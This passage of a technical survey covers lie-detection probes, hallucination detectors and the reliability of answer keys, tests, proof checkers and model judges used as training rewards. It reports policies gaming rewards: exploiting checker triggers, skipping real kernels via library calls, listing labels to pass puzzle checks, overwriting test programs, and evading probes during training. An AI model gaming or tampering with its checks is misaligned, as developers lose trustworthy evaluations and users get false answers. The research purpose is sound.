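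| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" in reply to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
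| New probe: facts, plus questions whose prompt demands the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All six earlier probes in the table fail the formatting test, and five of them almost always give the higher score to the false answer that follows instructions. In most of their training data, honest answers also followed instructions, so the probes learned to detect instruction-following. This is a concern for detecting sycophancy, because agreeing with a user may resemble following the user's instructions.

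The new probe has the same simple design as several of the others. Its advantage comes from training examples in which the true answer disobeys the prompt, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the character prompts is better evidence, because its training included no such characters. On the two other models, it scored at least 0.900 in every role-play test. Von Klinski and colleagues expect to find more misleading features. On one model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for such features but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

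The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly as a normal assistant. Their results therefore apply to cases where a model departs from what it usually says, and don't show how the probes would classify its sincere mistakes.

### Detectors trained on mistakes

Training a probe to detect a model's ordinary mistakes requires examples of them. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had three people mark each passage of a model's text that the source document didn't support. Probes trained on these marks worked well on the same task but poorly on others. Probes trained on errors that people had inserted deliberately didn't detect the model's own errors well.

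In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) replaced the human annotators with a language model. They studied models in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for every token. Their detector combines general measures of the activations with signals such as how evenly the router's scores are spread across the experts and how much the selected experts' outputs differ.

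To provide training data for the detector, two such models answered news questions from 2024 and 2025. A judge model, GLM-5.1, compared the answers with reference evidence and marked the unsupported parts. On 365 questions from January to June 2026, the best overall version of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.938 for one model and 0.928 for the other. The detector needs no human annotators, but its training labels still come from outside the model being checked, because the judge used reference evidence.

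The same judge labelled the test answers, so these figures partly measure agreement with the judge. Fonseca and colleagues checked its labels against human ones only on a small scale. The models answered each news question twice, once with the evidence and once without, so a detector could score higher by recognising which answers the models gave after seeing the evidence. This can't fully explain the results, because the detector still scored between 0.825 and 0.974 on three datasets where the models saw no evidence.

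Fonseca and colleagues note that measures of uncertainty can miss falsehoods learned from training data, because a model may repeat them without any sign of doubt. Their news questions largely avoid this problem because they cover events absent from the model's training data, so the model has to make up an answer. The detector scored 0.974 and 0.825 on one of the other three datasets, which targets common misconceptions, so the problem may be smaller than it sounds.

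### Are true examples enough?

All the detectors that learned from mistakes needed someone or something to label them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether correct examples alone could ever be enough. Their model of the problem has three parts:

- A *world* is the set K of all true statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds but doesn't know which is real.
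- The language model is the set G of statements it can produce. It hallucinates if any of them lies outside K.
- The detector sees the true statements one at a time, in any order. It can ask whether a statement belongs to a possible world or to G, and after each example it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate this with sets of multiples. Each possible world is the set of multiples of 1, 2, 3 or some other whole number, and the real world is the set of even numbers. A model that produces only multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but one that produces multiples of 3 does, because 3 and 9 are odd. Every even number is also a multiple of 1, so no example from the real world can rule out the world in which all numbers are true.

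They prove that a detector exists exactly when it is possible to identify the real world, K, from its examples, which is called *language identification in the limit*. One direction is simple because a detector that has identified K can check the model's statements against it one by one. For the other direction, they run the detector on each possible world as if that world were a language model. The examples eventually rule out any world that lacks a true statement, and the detector rules out any that contains a false one, which leaves only K.

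The paper's example doesn't support its conclusion, however. The paper claims that no detector exists for the sets of multiples, but the even numbers can be identified because the smallest number shown will eventually be 2. The same method works for every other set of multiples, and these sets satisfy the condition for identifiability that the paper quotes.

One collection that defeats every detector contains the set of all natural numbers and, for each n, the set of numbers from 1 to n. Suppose the model produces every natural number. An opponent shows the detector 1 over and over. Since 1 may be the only true statement, the detector must eventually report a hallucination. The opponent then shows 2 until the detector reports another hallucination, then 3, and so on. If this continues forever, the opponent shows every number, so every number is true and the model never hallucinates, yet the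 detector reports hallucinations infinitely often.

The difficulty disappears if the detector sees every statement labelled as true or false, because it then only has to check whether the model produces any of the false ones. This works for every list of possible worlds.

The theorem leaves out much of the practical problem. It allows unlimited time and assumes that labels contain no errors and every statement is clearly true or false. It concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas a training reward has to score particular answers and can be useful with a J well below 1. The theorem's detector uses only the model's outputs, not its activations.

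Correct examples are enough if, for every statement, each possible world contains either the statement or its negation, but not both, because then no world can be contained in another. For example, if it is true that the Earth is not flat, then the statement that it is flat must be false. The impossibility therefore applies where truths don't explicitly rule out falsehoods, as is often the case in ordinary text.

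Karbasi and colleagues see their result as support for RLHF, which lets people mark bad answers. But the theorem requires labels for *false* statements, which preferences don't supply. The labels could come from experts or any other method of identifying false statements.

### Probes as rewards

A developer can subtract a probe's score from the reward for an answer. In Papadatos and Freedman's experiment, mentioned earlier, the agreement score came from a linear probe that detects signs of sycophancy in the reward model's activations. A developer who uses such a penalty still needs a way to tell when the user is wrong.

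A truth probe could supply this information, and the penalty would then apply only to answers that agree with the user and that the probe marks as false. But if the probe follows the user's opinion, as most methods partly followed the professor's, it will miss the falsehoods that the penalty should catch. Training a model against a probe can also weaken the probe, because the model may learn to change its activations without becoming more truthful. The title of a 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave, which von Klinski and colleagues cite, gives both possible outcomes: *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

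The results suggest two precautions. A developer can run the truth probe on the claim without the conversation that contains the user's opinion. The developer can also include many cases in which the user is wrong in the probe's training data, much as von Klinski and colleagues included prompts that demanded a wrong answer. To build such cases, the developer must already know which answers are true.

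## How far can answer keys, tests and proof checkers be trusted?

A useful probe needs labels from someone who already knows which answers are true. A developer who has an answer key or software tests can skip the probe and use a program to reward correct answers directly. The reward doesn't depend on what the user hopes to hear. If the developer adds a user's mistaken suggestion to a question from the key, an answer that agrees with the suggestion still gets no reward. But these programs have faults, and a policy can learn to exploit some of them.

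### How each check produces a reward

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used a typical checker for mathematics. It takes the final answer from the box where the model must write it, converts it to a standard form, for example by turning fractions into decimals, and compares it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because the reward depends only on whether the two results agree, a correct answer gets 0 if the key is wrong, and an answer with faulty reasoning gets 1 if its result is right.

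Programs need a different check, because two correct programs can look nothing alike. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, trained a model to write kernels, small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics chips. Their test compiles each program o, runs it on five random inputs $x_1$ to $x_5$, and compares the outputs with those of a trusted program g:

$$\text{correct} = \text{compiled} \times \prod_{l=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\left[o(x_l) = g(x_l)\right]$$

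Each factor is 1 or 0, so a single mismatch reduces the reward to zero. A program that fails on 10% of inputs has a 59% chance of passing five random tests, but only a 0.5% chance of passing fifty. If it fails on one input in a thousand, it will pass all fifty about 95% of the time. Tests show that a program works on the inputs tested, but they can easily miss rare failures.

Proof checkers cover every case. In the language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes both the statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from rewards based on these checks. Gupta and Joshi point out that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and that someone still has to translate the original question into that statement. Suppose a question concerns whole numbers greater than 2, and the translator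 accidentally writes "greater than 2 and less than 1". No number meets both conditions, so any claim about all such numbers is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a proof that has nothing to do with the question.

For answers in ordinary language, developers often give a model judge the reference answer and ask whether the response agrees with it. This is easier than grading without a reference, because the judge doesn't have to work out the answer and only has to recognise that, for example, "about a third" and "roughly 33%" mean the same thing. The judge can still get this comparison wrong, in which case the reward is wrong too.

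### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Two methods dispense with the judge but keep the answer key. In VeriFree, the policy writes out its reasoning z on a question x. The developer then puts the reference answer y* after the reasoning and reads off the probability that the policy gives it:

$$r = \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_i p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the i-th token of the reference answer. When there is only one correct answer and one way to write it, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from an exact comparison. For example, if some reasoning makes the reference answer 80% probable, an exact comparison would give 1 about four times out of five and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.8 every time.

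Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the product of token probabilities with their average, because one improbable token can make the product very small. In their example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the average probability that the policy gives the reference answer without any reasoning. The reward is therefore 0.15 if reasoning raises the average from 0.6 to 0.75, and it is set to zero if reasoning lowers the average.

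To test the probability reward, people marked eight answers from a publicly released model to each of 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones. On the general questions, a rule-based checker had an AUROC of 0.61 and a model trained as a checker had 0.69. Gupta and Joshi reported an AUROC of about 0.90 for the probability reward. On mathematics, the rule-based checker already had 0.95, so there was little room for improvement.

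Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. Their method scored 53.6, rule-based rewards 52.6, the trained checker 52.0 and VeriFree 49.4. They ran VeriFree themselves because its developers had published results only for newer Qwen models, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to it. VeriFree also leaves out questions whose reference answers are longer than seven tokens. On a Llama model, their method's advantage over rule-based rewards was larger, 42.3 against 38.5, so it isn't specific to Qwen.

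The policy's own probabilities determine this reward, but unlike a certainty reward, it also depends on the answer key. A policy that is confident of a wrong answer gives the reference answer a low probability and earns little. The method does, however, give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference. Also, because RLPR replaces the policy's final answer with the reference before computing the reward, a response that reasons well but states the wrong result earns as much as one that states the right result.

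### How often each check is wrong

The errors of each type of check tend to run in one direction.

| Check | What a reward certifies | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based comparison with a key | The final answer matches the key | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Software tests | The program works on the inputs tried | Accepts programs that fail on other inputs |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Accepts a proof of the wrong statement |
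| Model judge with a reference answer | The judge thinks the answers agree | Accepts wrong answers |
| Probability of the reference answer | The reasoning makes the reference answer probable | Undervalues correct answers in other words |

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi report that the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the model judge.

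Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, these checkers rejected, on average, 7% to 14% of correct answers to mathematics problems but 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. Results also vary with the checker's configuration. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewritten reference answers, all mathematically equivalent to the originals.

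An often-cited figure for rule-based checkers is that about 38% of the responses they reject are correct. The false negative rate instead measures the share of all correct responses that a checker rejects, and the two can differ widely. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, the 38% figure implies a false negative rate of about 16% when 80% of all responses are correct, and about 63% when half are.

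Answer keys are sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and in 62% of a sample of database questions that Zhu and Kang examined in 2026. Zhu and Kang also collected a model's apparently wrong answers to use as deliberately false labels, but found that 16.4% were correct, because the keys were incomplete or the comparison failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

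The usual fault in tests is that they are too easy to pass. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, about 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%. For MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set had faults too.

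Larger software tasks have the same problem. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software, and a 2026 audit by Rajan looked for repairs that pass the tests without fixing the fault. A program found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks on its first attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts. The share of ordinary wrong answers that pass could be much lower, because these percentages count tasks where at least one such repair was found. Having models write better tests isn't a simple solution, because 61.9% of the tests they wrote in the audit wrongly rejected the official repair.

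A program can also pass every test without doing what the developer wanted. Woo and colleagues found that models often called a ready-made library to do the calculation instead of writing a kernel. The output was right, so these invalid kernels passed the tests. Two earlier models that other teams had trained to write kernels took this shortcut more often than the models they started from, which suggests that training had encouraged it.

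In formal mathematics, a 2026 audit of five Lean benchmarks listed 4,833 faults. Some statements were trivially true, like one about numbers both greater than 2 and less than 1, and others were impossible to prove. The auditors demonstrated 398 of the faults mechanically, and many of the others rest on judgement. Automatic translation adds errors too. When one system translated answers into Lean before proving them, 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong even though a proof had passed.

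Model judges are the most vulnerable to manipulation. Zhao and colleagues, as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, gave judges short, meaningless responses. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. These models are old and newer ones may resist better, but larger judges did not consistently resist better than smaller ones. Huang and colleagues found that simple tricks worked up to 77.9% of the time on judges that write out a verdict, while models that directly output a score resisted them well.

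### What J predicts when errors are random

An error rate by itself doesn't determine what training will do. Rad and colleagues work out the consequences for errors that occur at random, with fixed chances FP and FN. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. Under GRPO, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The gap J/σ between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers, which the first section introduced, drives the change. The other factors make learning slow when almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong. None of them is ever negative, so the sign of J alone decides whether errors die out or take over.

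Suppose half of the answers are right and the checker reverses a random share of all its verdicts. Reversing 20% gives a J of 0.6, and the policy learns at 60% of the normal speed. Reversing 40% gives a J of 0.2 and 20% of the normal speed. At 50%, J is zero and learning stops. Rad and colleagues describe the effect as "rate, not fate" because, with unlimited training, the policy should reach the same accuracy at any J above zero.

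The paper tests the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs, with varying amounts of error artificially added to the checker. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But with J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when the checker's errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives. Training with an error-free checker reached 20.8.

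The formula may explain this, because σ also depends on the kind of error. If 10% of a policy's answers are correct, a checker with an FP of 0.1 and an FN of 0.6 rarely gives a reward, so σ is small and J/σ is about 0.89. If the two error rates are swapped, J/σ drops to 0.62. When 90% of answers are correct, these two values are reversed. False positives should therefore do more harm on problems that are hard for the model, as these were, and false negatives should do more harm on easy ones.

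### How much random error can training survive?

The experiment by Lv and colleagues mentioned earlier was a more extreme test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, and its score on MATH-500 began at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% without reward errors and reached 72.02% when they reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model stopped learning only when they reversed the rewards on half of the questions.

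The loss of only 4 points is easy to misread because Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on whole questions. J was −1 on 40% of the questions and 1 on the rest, which averages to 0.2. The policy got a reward for every wrong answer on a reversed question, so it could improve only because habits from the other 60% carried over.

Those habits may have needed little correction. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning, regardless of the answer, and the score peaked at 70.21% before declining. Most of the gain therefore required no information about correctness. Random rewards similarly raised the scores of a related Qwen model. The tolerance for error is better evidence of what Qwen had already learned than of how reliable a checker must be.

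Results from other models support this. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning, since Llama did poorly even without errors. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also finds that methods with noisy rewards work on Qwen2.5 but not on Llama or OLMo, a family of open models.

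The effect of random errors also depends on the training method. The prediction of equal final accuracy assumes unlimited time and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues with a fixed budget and such a penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Researchers disagree about which random errors do more harm. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing single answers only slows learning, so they reversed whole questions. Plesner and colleagues found almost the opposite in programming. Reversing 10% of single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2.

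Errors in an answer key are a greater concern when they match the mistakes of the model being trained. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the key and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of it. Letting a similar model write the key risks introducing such errors, which aren't independent of the answers the key is meant to check.

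### When the policy can learn to trigger an error

The policy can't make a false positive more likely when the checker's errors are random, but if the checker always accepts answers with a certain feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature. Egashira and colleagues compared the two cases in their experiments with decimal sums. The table shows the share of correct answers after training, as judged by a checker that makes no errors.

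| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain harmless word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
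| Accepts any answer with a certain harmful word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did modest damage, even at a rate of 50%. Systematically rejecting answers in a particular format did almost no harm to either model, because the models could switch to another format. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved.

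Systematically accepting near misses was far worse. Nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stopped because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. Even before training, Qwen got 53.3% right when the researchers made its choice of tokens less random, so part of the gain from training came from the same effect.

The sign of J does not explain the last two rows, where accuracy collapsed. In both cases the checker accepted every correct answer, so FN was 0 and J equaled 1 − FP, which cannot be negative. If only the sign of J mattered, accuracy could only have risen or stalled.

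A high J at the start of training can be misleading. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time and gives a wrong answer containing the trigger 10% of the time. The false positive rate is 10/95, so J is about 0.89, and a developer who measured it only at this point would expect excellent results. Under the idealised updates described earlier, correct answers and wrong answers with the trigger earn the same reward and keep their ratio of one to two, while all other answers disappear. Accuracy therefore rises only to 33%, and J falls to zero because every remaining wrong answer contains the trigger.

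Whether training stalls or collapses depends on what comes with the trigger. The harmless word simply became an opening to normal calculations. The harmful one belonged to a style in which the model presented made-up results, and by rewarding the word, the checker rewarded the style. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

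where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger and A* is the advantage each would get from a faultless checker. If C is positive, the trigger tends to accompany correct answers.

They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, one at a time. A trigger that appeared in 12% of the original answers and had a C of 0.27 led to 68% accuracy. Another was almost as common but had a C of −0.13, and it led to 2% accuracy. A third had a C of −0.14 but appeared in only 6% of answers. OLMo mostly stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy. Developers could estimate a trigger's frequency and C before training, but only for triggers they already suspect.

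A checker with a lower overall error rate can even produce a worse policy. When the team narrowed the near-miss rule to accept only errors on one side of the true value, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy ended up worse because it had learned to skew its answers toward that side.

Making the fault less reliable reduced the damage. When the harmful word earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all. The starting model matters too. An instruction-tuned Qwen never used the harmful word, so it never received the undeserved reward and trained almost normally.

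Egashira and colleagues planted these faults in a simple task, but policies have also found faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe training on mathematics problems with a model judge that answered yes or no. Five of the 10 runs collapsed, mostly into useless outputs that the judge accepted. In Zhao's study, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same meaningless phrase.

Not every loophole ends this way. In a study of MBPP's incomplete tests, the faults raised the reward during training, but accuracy on other problems was unaffected and false positives didn't increase over 800 steps. A wrong program usually passes a weak test because of a detail specific to that problem, so the policy may have no general exploit to learn. Tests that pass many wrong programs can therefore be safer to train on than a judge that has a lower error rate but a weakness that can be exploited on every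 problem.

### Remedies and what researchers tested them on

If a developer knows FP and FN, simple arithmetic can correct the rewards on average. Cai and colleagues propose two versions. The first replaces each reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FP}}{J}$$

With an FP of 0.1 and an FN of 0.2, J is 0.7, so an accepted answer gets about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0. But dividing by a small J magnifies chance variation, and FP is hard to measure. The second version needs only FN. It weights accepted answers by FN and rejected answers by FN − 1, so correct answers average 0 and wrong ones −J.

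To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small model judge. Suppose the rules accept 800 answers and reject 200, and the judge overturns 5 rejections in a sample of 20. That suggests the judge would overturn about 50 of all 200 rejections, which gives a false negative rate of 50/850, or about 6%.

Neither version can identify which rewards are wrong. GRPO would cancel the correction when it subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after that step. Egashira and colleagues consider it effectively a change in the learning rate. Such a change would help when errors only slow learning, but it wouldn't remove a trigger.

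The table shows how researchers tested this and other remedies. The results come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, except for the work of Cai and Egashira. The scores in the first row also come from the survey.

| Remedy | Error in the test | Result | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for known error rates | Rejections that depend on format | Score of 31.2, against 20.4 without it | Failed when the key contained the model's own mistakes |
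| Ask a small model about rejected answers | Natural false negatives of rules | 2.6 to 2.8 points more, for 6% more time per step | Nobody reported the small model's false positives |
| Retrain a judge on inputs that fooled it | Triggers that a search had found | Prevented all eight collapses | New triggers still succeeded 9% to 31% of the time |
| Repair the worst tests | Incomplete software tests | 18 repairs removed about half of the false positives | Only helps where someone has looked |
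| Alternate with a faultless checker | Plateaus and collapse | Every tenth step cured most plateaus; collapse needed every second step | The policy usually kept producing the trigger |
| Penalise internal signs of cheating | Tampering with the test program | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of answers | Accuracy reached only 12% |

Having a model judge recheck every answer that the rules reject can make grading worse. With the error rates from MATH-500, if the two make their mistakes independently, the false negative rate falls from 10.4% to 1.7%, but the false positive rate rises from 0 to 33.6%, so J drops from 0.90 to 0.65. With these figures, the second checker helps only if it accepts fewer than about 9% of wrong answers. A small model trained for the purpose may well achieve that, but its false positive rate is missing, so we can't tell.

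Woo and colleagues combine checks in the opposite way. A kernel must pass the tests, as well as simple rules and a model judge that look for shortcuts. The reward is the product of all the verdicts, so a kernel that fails the tests earns nothing even if the judge is too lenient. A judge that is too strict can still reject a good kernel, but the experiments with decimal sums suggest that this is usually the less harmful mistake. Woo and colleagues' model produced far fewer invalid kernels than the two earlier models.

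A more accurate checker doesn't always train a better policy. One trained judge, xVerify, was far more accurate than a standard rule-based program on a fixed set of answers, but it added only 0.8 points when used as a reward. The answers in a fixed set come from models that haven't yet been rewarded for fooling the judge. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. They found only seven studies that tried defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no remedy shown to work against every kind of error.

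### Can a policy game these rewards?

Developers often choose automatic checks because they seem impossible to cheat. Gupta and Joshi quote two examples. Srivastava and Aggarwal argue in a 2026 survey that rewards from these checks effectively eliminate reward hacking, because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. The developers of PRIME, a training method, call exact comparison with an answer key unhackable.

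This claim is close to correct for problems with a short, definite answer and a sound key. Persuasive wording won't make a program accept 13 as the answer to 7 × 6. The rule-based checker in Cai's comparison accepted no wrong answers, and in the experiments with decimal sums, even a checker that rejected half of the correct answers did limited harm.

A check fails when passing it doesn't mean the task was done correctly. A compiler confirms that a program is valid code, which is little evidence that the program does its job. The Lean kernel can correctly verify a proof of a statement that misrepresents the question. Helff and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles that required finding a general rule, but their checker looked only at the resulting labels. The models began to list the labels one by one. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles, and the checker accepted every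 list.

Policies can also tamper with the check if they have access to it. Khalifa and colleagues let eight models work where they could overwrite the test program, and two of them learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. In a separate experiment, they first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these models then began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real accuracy collapsed. Keeping the test program out of the policy's reach removes this risk, and so does filtering the examples by whether the solutions really work.

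Comparing a model's answer with a sound answer key is hard to game because the comparison checks only one short result. It ignores the rest of the response, so a model can earn full marks with the right number and a false explanation, and the user may believe both.

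## How can factual claims be checked, and how should guesses be scored?

An answer key works for questions with one short answer, but no key covers the dozens of statements in a biography. Training on mathematics and code doesn't necessarily make such statements more accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. On average, web search results supported 44.7% of its claims, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the extra training in reasoning.

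Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers therefore requires another source of information, usually documents, and a rule for how much to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know.

### From an answer to a score

Most evidence-based rewards follow the same steps. Suppose a model writes that the railway station from the earlier example opened on 12 May 1874, has two platforms and stands on a coastal line.

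1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that can each be true or false. Here there are three.
2. A search engine looks for passages relevant to each claim.
3. A model judge compares each claim with the passages and labels it supported or unsupported.
4. A program combines the labels, usually by dividing the number of supported claims by the total. If the passages confirm the platforms and the line but not the date, the answer scores 2/3. This share is its *factual precision*.

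Researchers first developed this procedure to evaluate models. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 and applied it to biographies, and Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024. A later system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Tian and colleagues (2023) used automatic factuality scores to pair more accurate answers with less accurate ones, then trained a model to prefer the more accurate ones.

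Researchers build such pairs before training starts, so the model gets no feedback on the new answers it learns to write. Scoring those answers during training was too slow because VeriScore took about two minutes for each. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by processing all the claims at once, which made VeriScore practical as a reward.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

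A model can achieve perfect precision by making one safe statement. It can also recite correct facts that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, a model that had to say who Leon Wildes was called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts:

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + w_1 \ln(1+F) + w_2 R$$

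F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. R is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the importance of detail and relevance.

The extra 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer with three supported claims out of three scores 0.75, while one with 24 out of 30 scores 0.77. With $w_1$ = 0.1, the detail term widens the gap by raising the scores to 0.89 and 1.10.

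The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($w_1$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
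| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($w_1$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($w_1$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Using only the precision and detail terms gave the best factual scores but the least useful answers, because the model padded its answers with true but irrelevant general statements. Adding the relevance term largely solved this. The paper's main model omits the detail term, although the abstract presents all three as part of the method.

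A faster version of VeriScore supplied the reward and the original graded the final answers, though the two used different language models. No people checked the results. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning what this kind of checker accepts.

Other teams have changed which statements earn the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards coverage as well as precision, using a checklist of facts prepared in advance so that training needs no live searches. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes rewarding the model for each sentence of its reasoning that follows from the evidence, as well as for a correct final answer. This addresses right answers that come with false explanations.

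### No reward after a single contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) replaced the share of supported claims with one yes-or-no verdict. Before training, they searched the web and stored up to ten pages for each prompt. During training, a retriever selected the eight stored passages that best matched the prompt and the answer, and a judge model, Qwen3-32B, checked the whole answer against them. The reward was 0 if the judge found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

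The table compares this reward with two others on Qwen3-8B. The chat score comes from AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares answers to everyday requests.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality, rated by a model judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
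| No contradiction | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

VeriScore's partial credit encourages padding. Adding ten true but trivial claims raises a score from 8/10 to 18/20. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer that contains a contradiction fails no matter how many true statements it includes. But Chen, Asai and colleagues appear to have used VeriScore without the relevance term that reduced padding in the other experiments, so their comparison doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward is better than a well-designed partial one.

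Most of what the model stopped saying was wrong. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions, the published percentages imply that, per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 71 to 27, correct answers fell from about 20 to 18, and admissions of ignorance rose from about 8 to 55. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

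The reward alone doesn't explain this good result. "I don't know" contradicts nothing and always earns 1, while an answer earns 1 only if it is right, so a policy that only maximized the reward would never answer. Long answers are also at a disadvantage. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of earning 1, and one with 30 claims has only a 21% chance.

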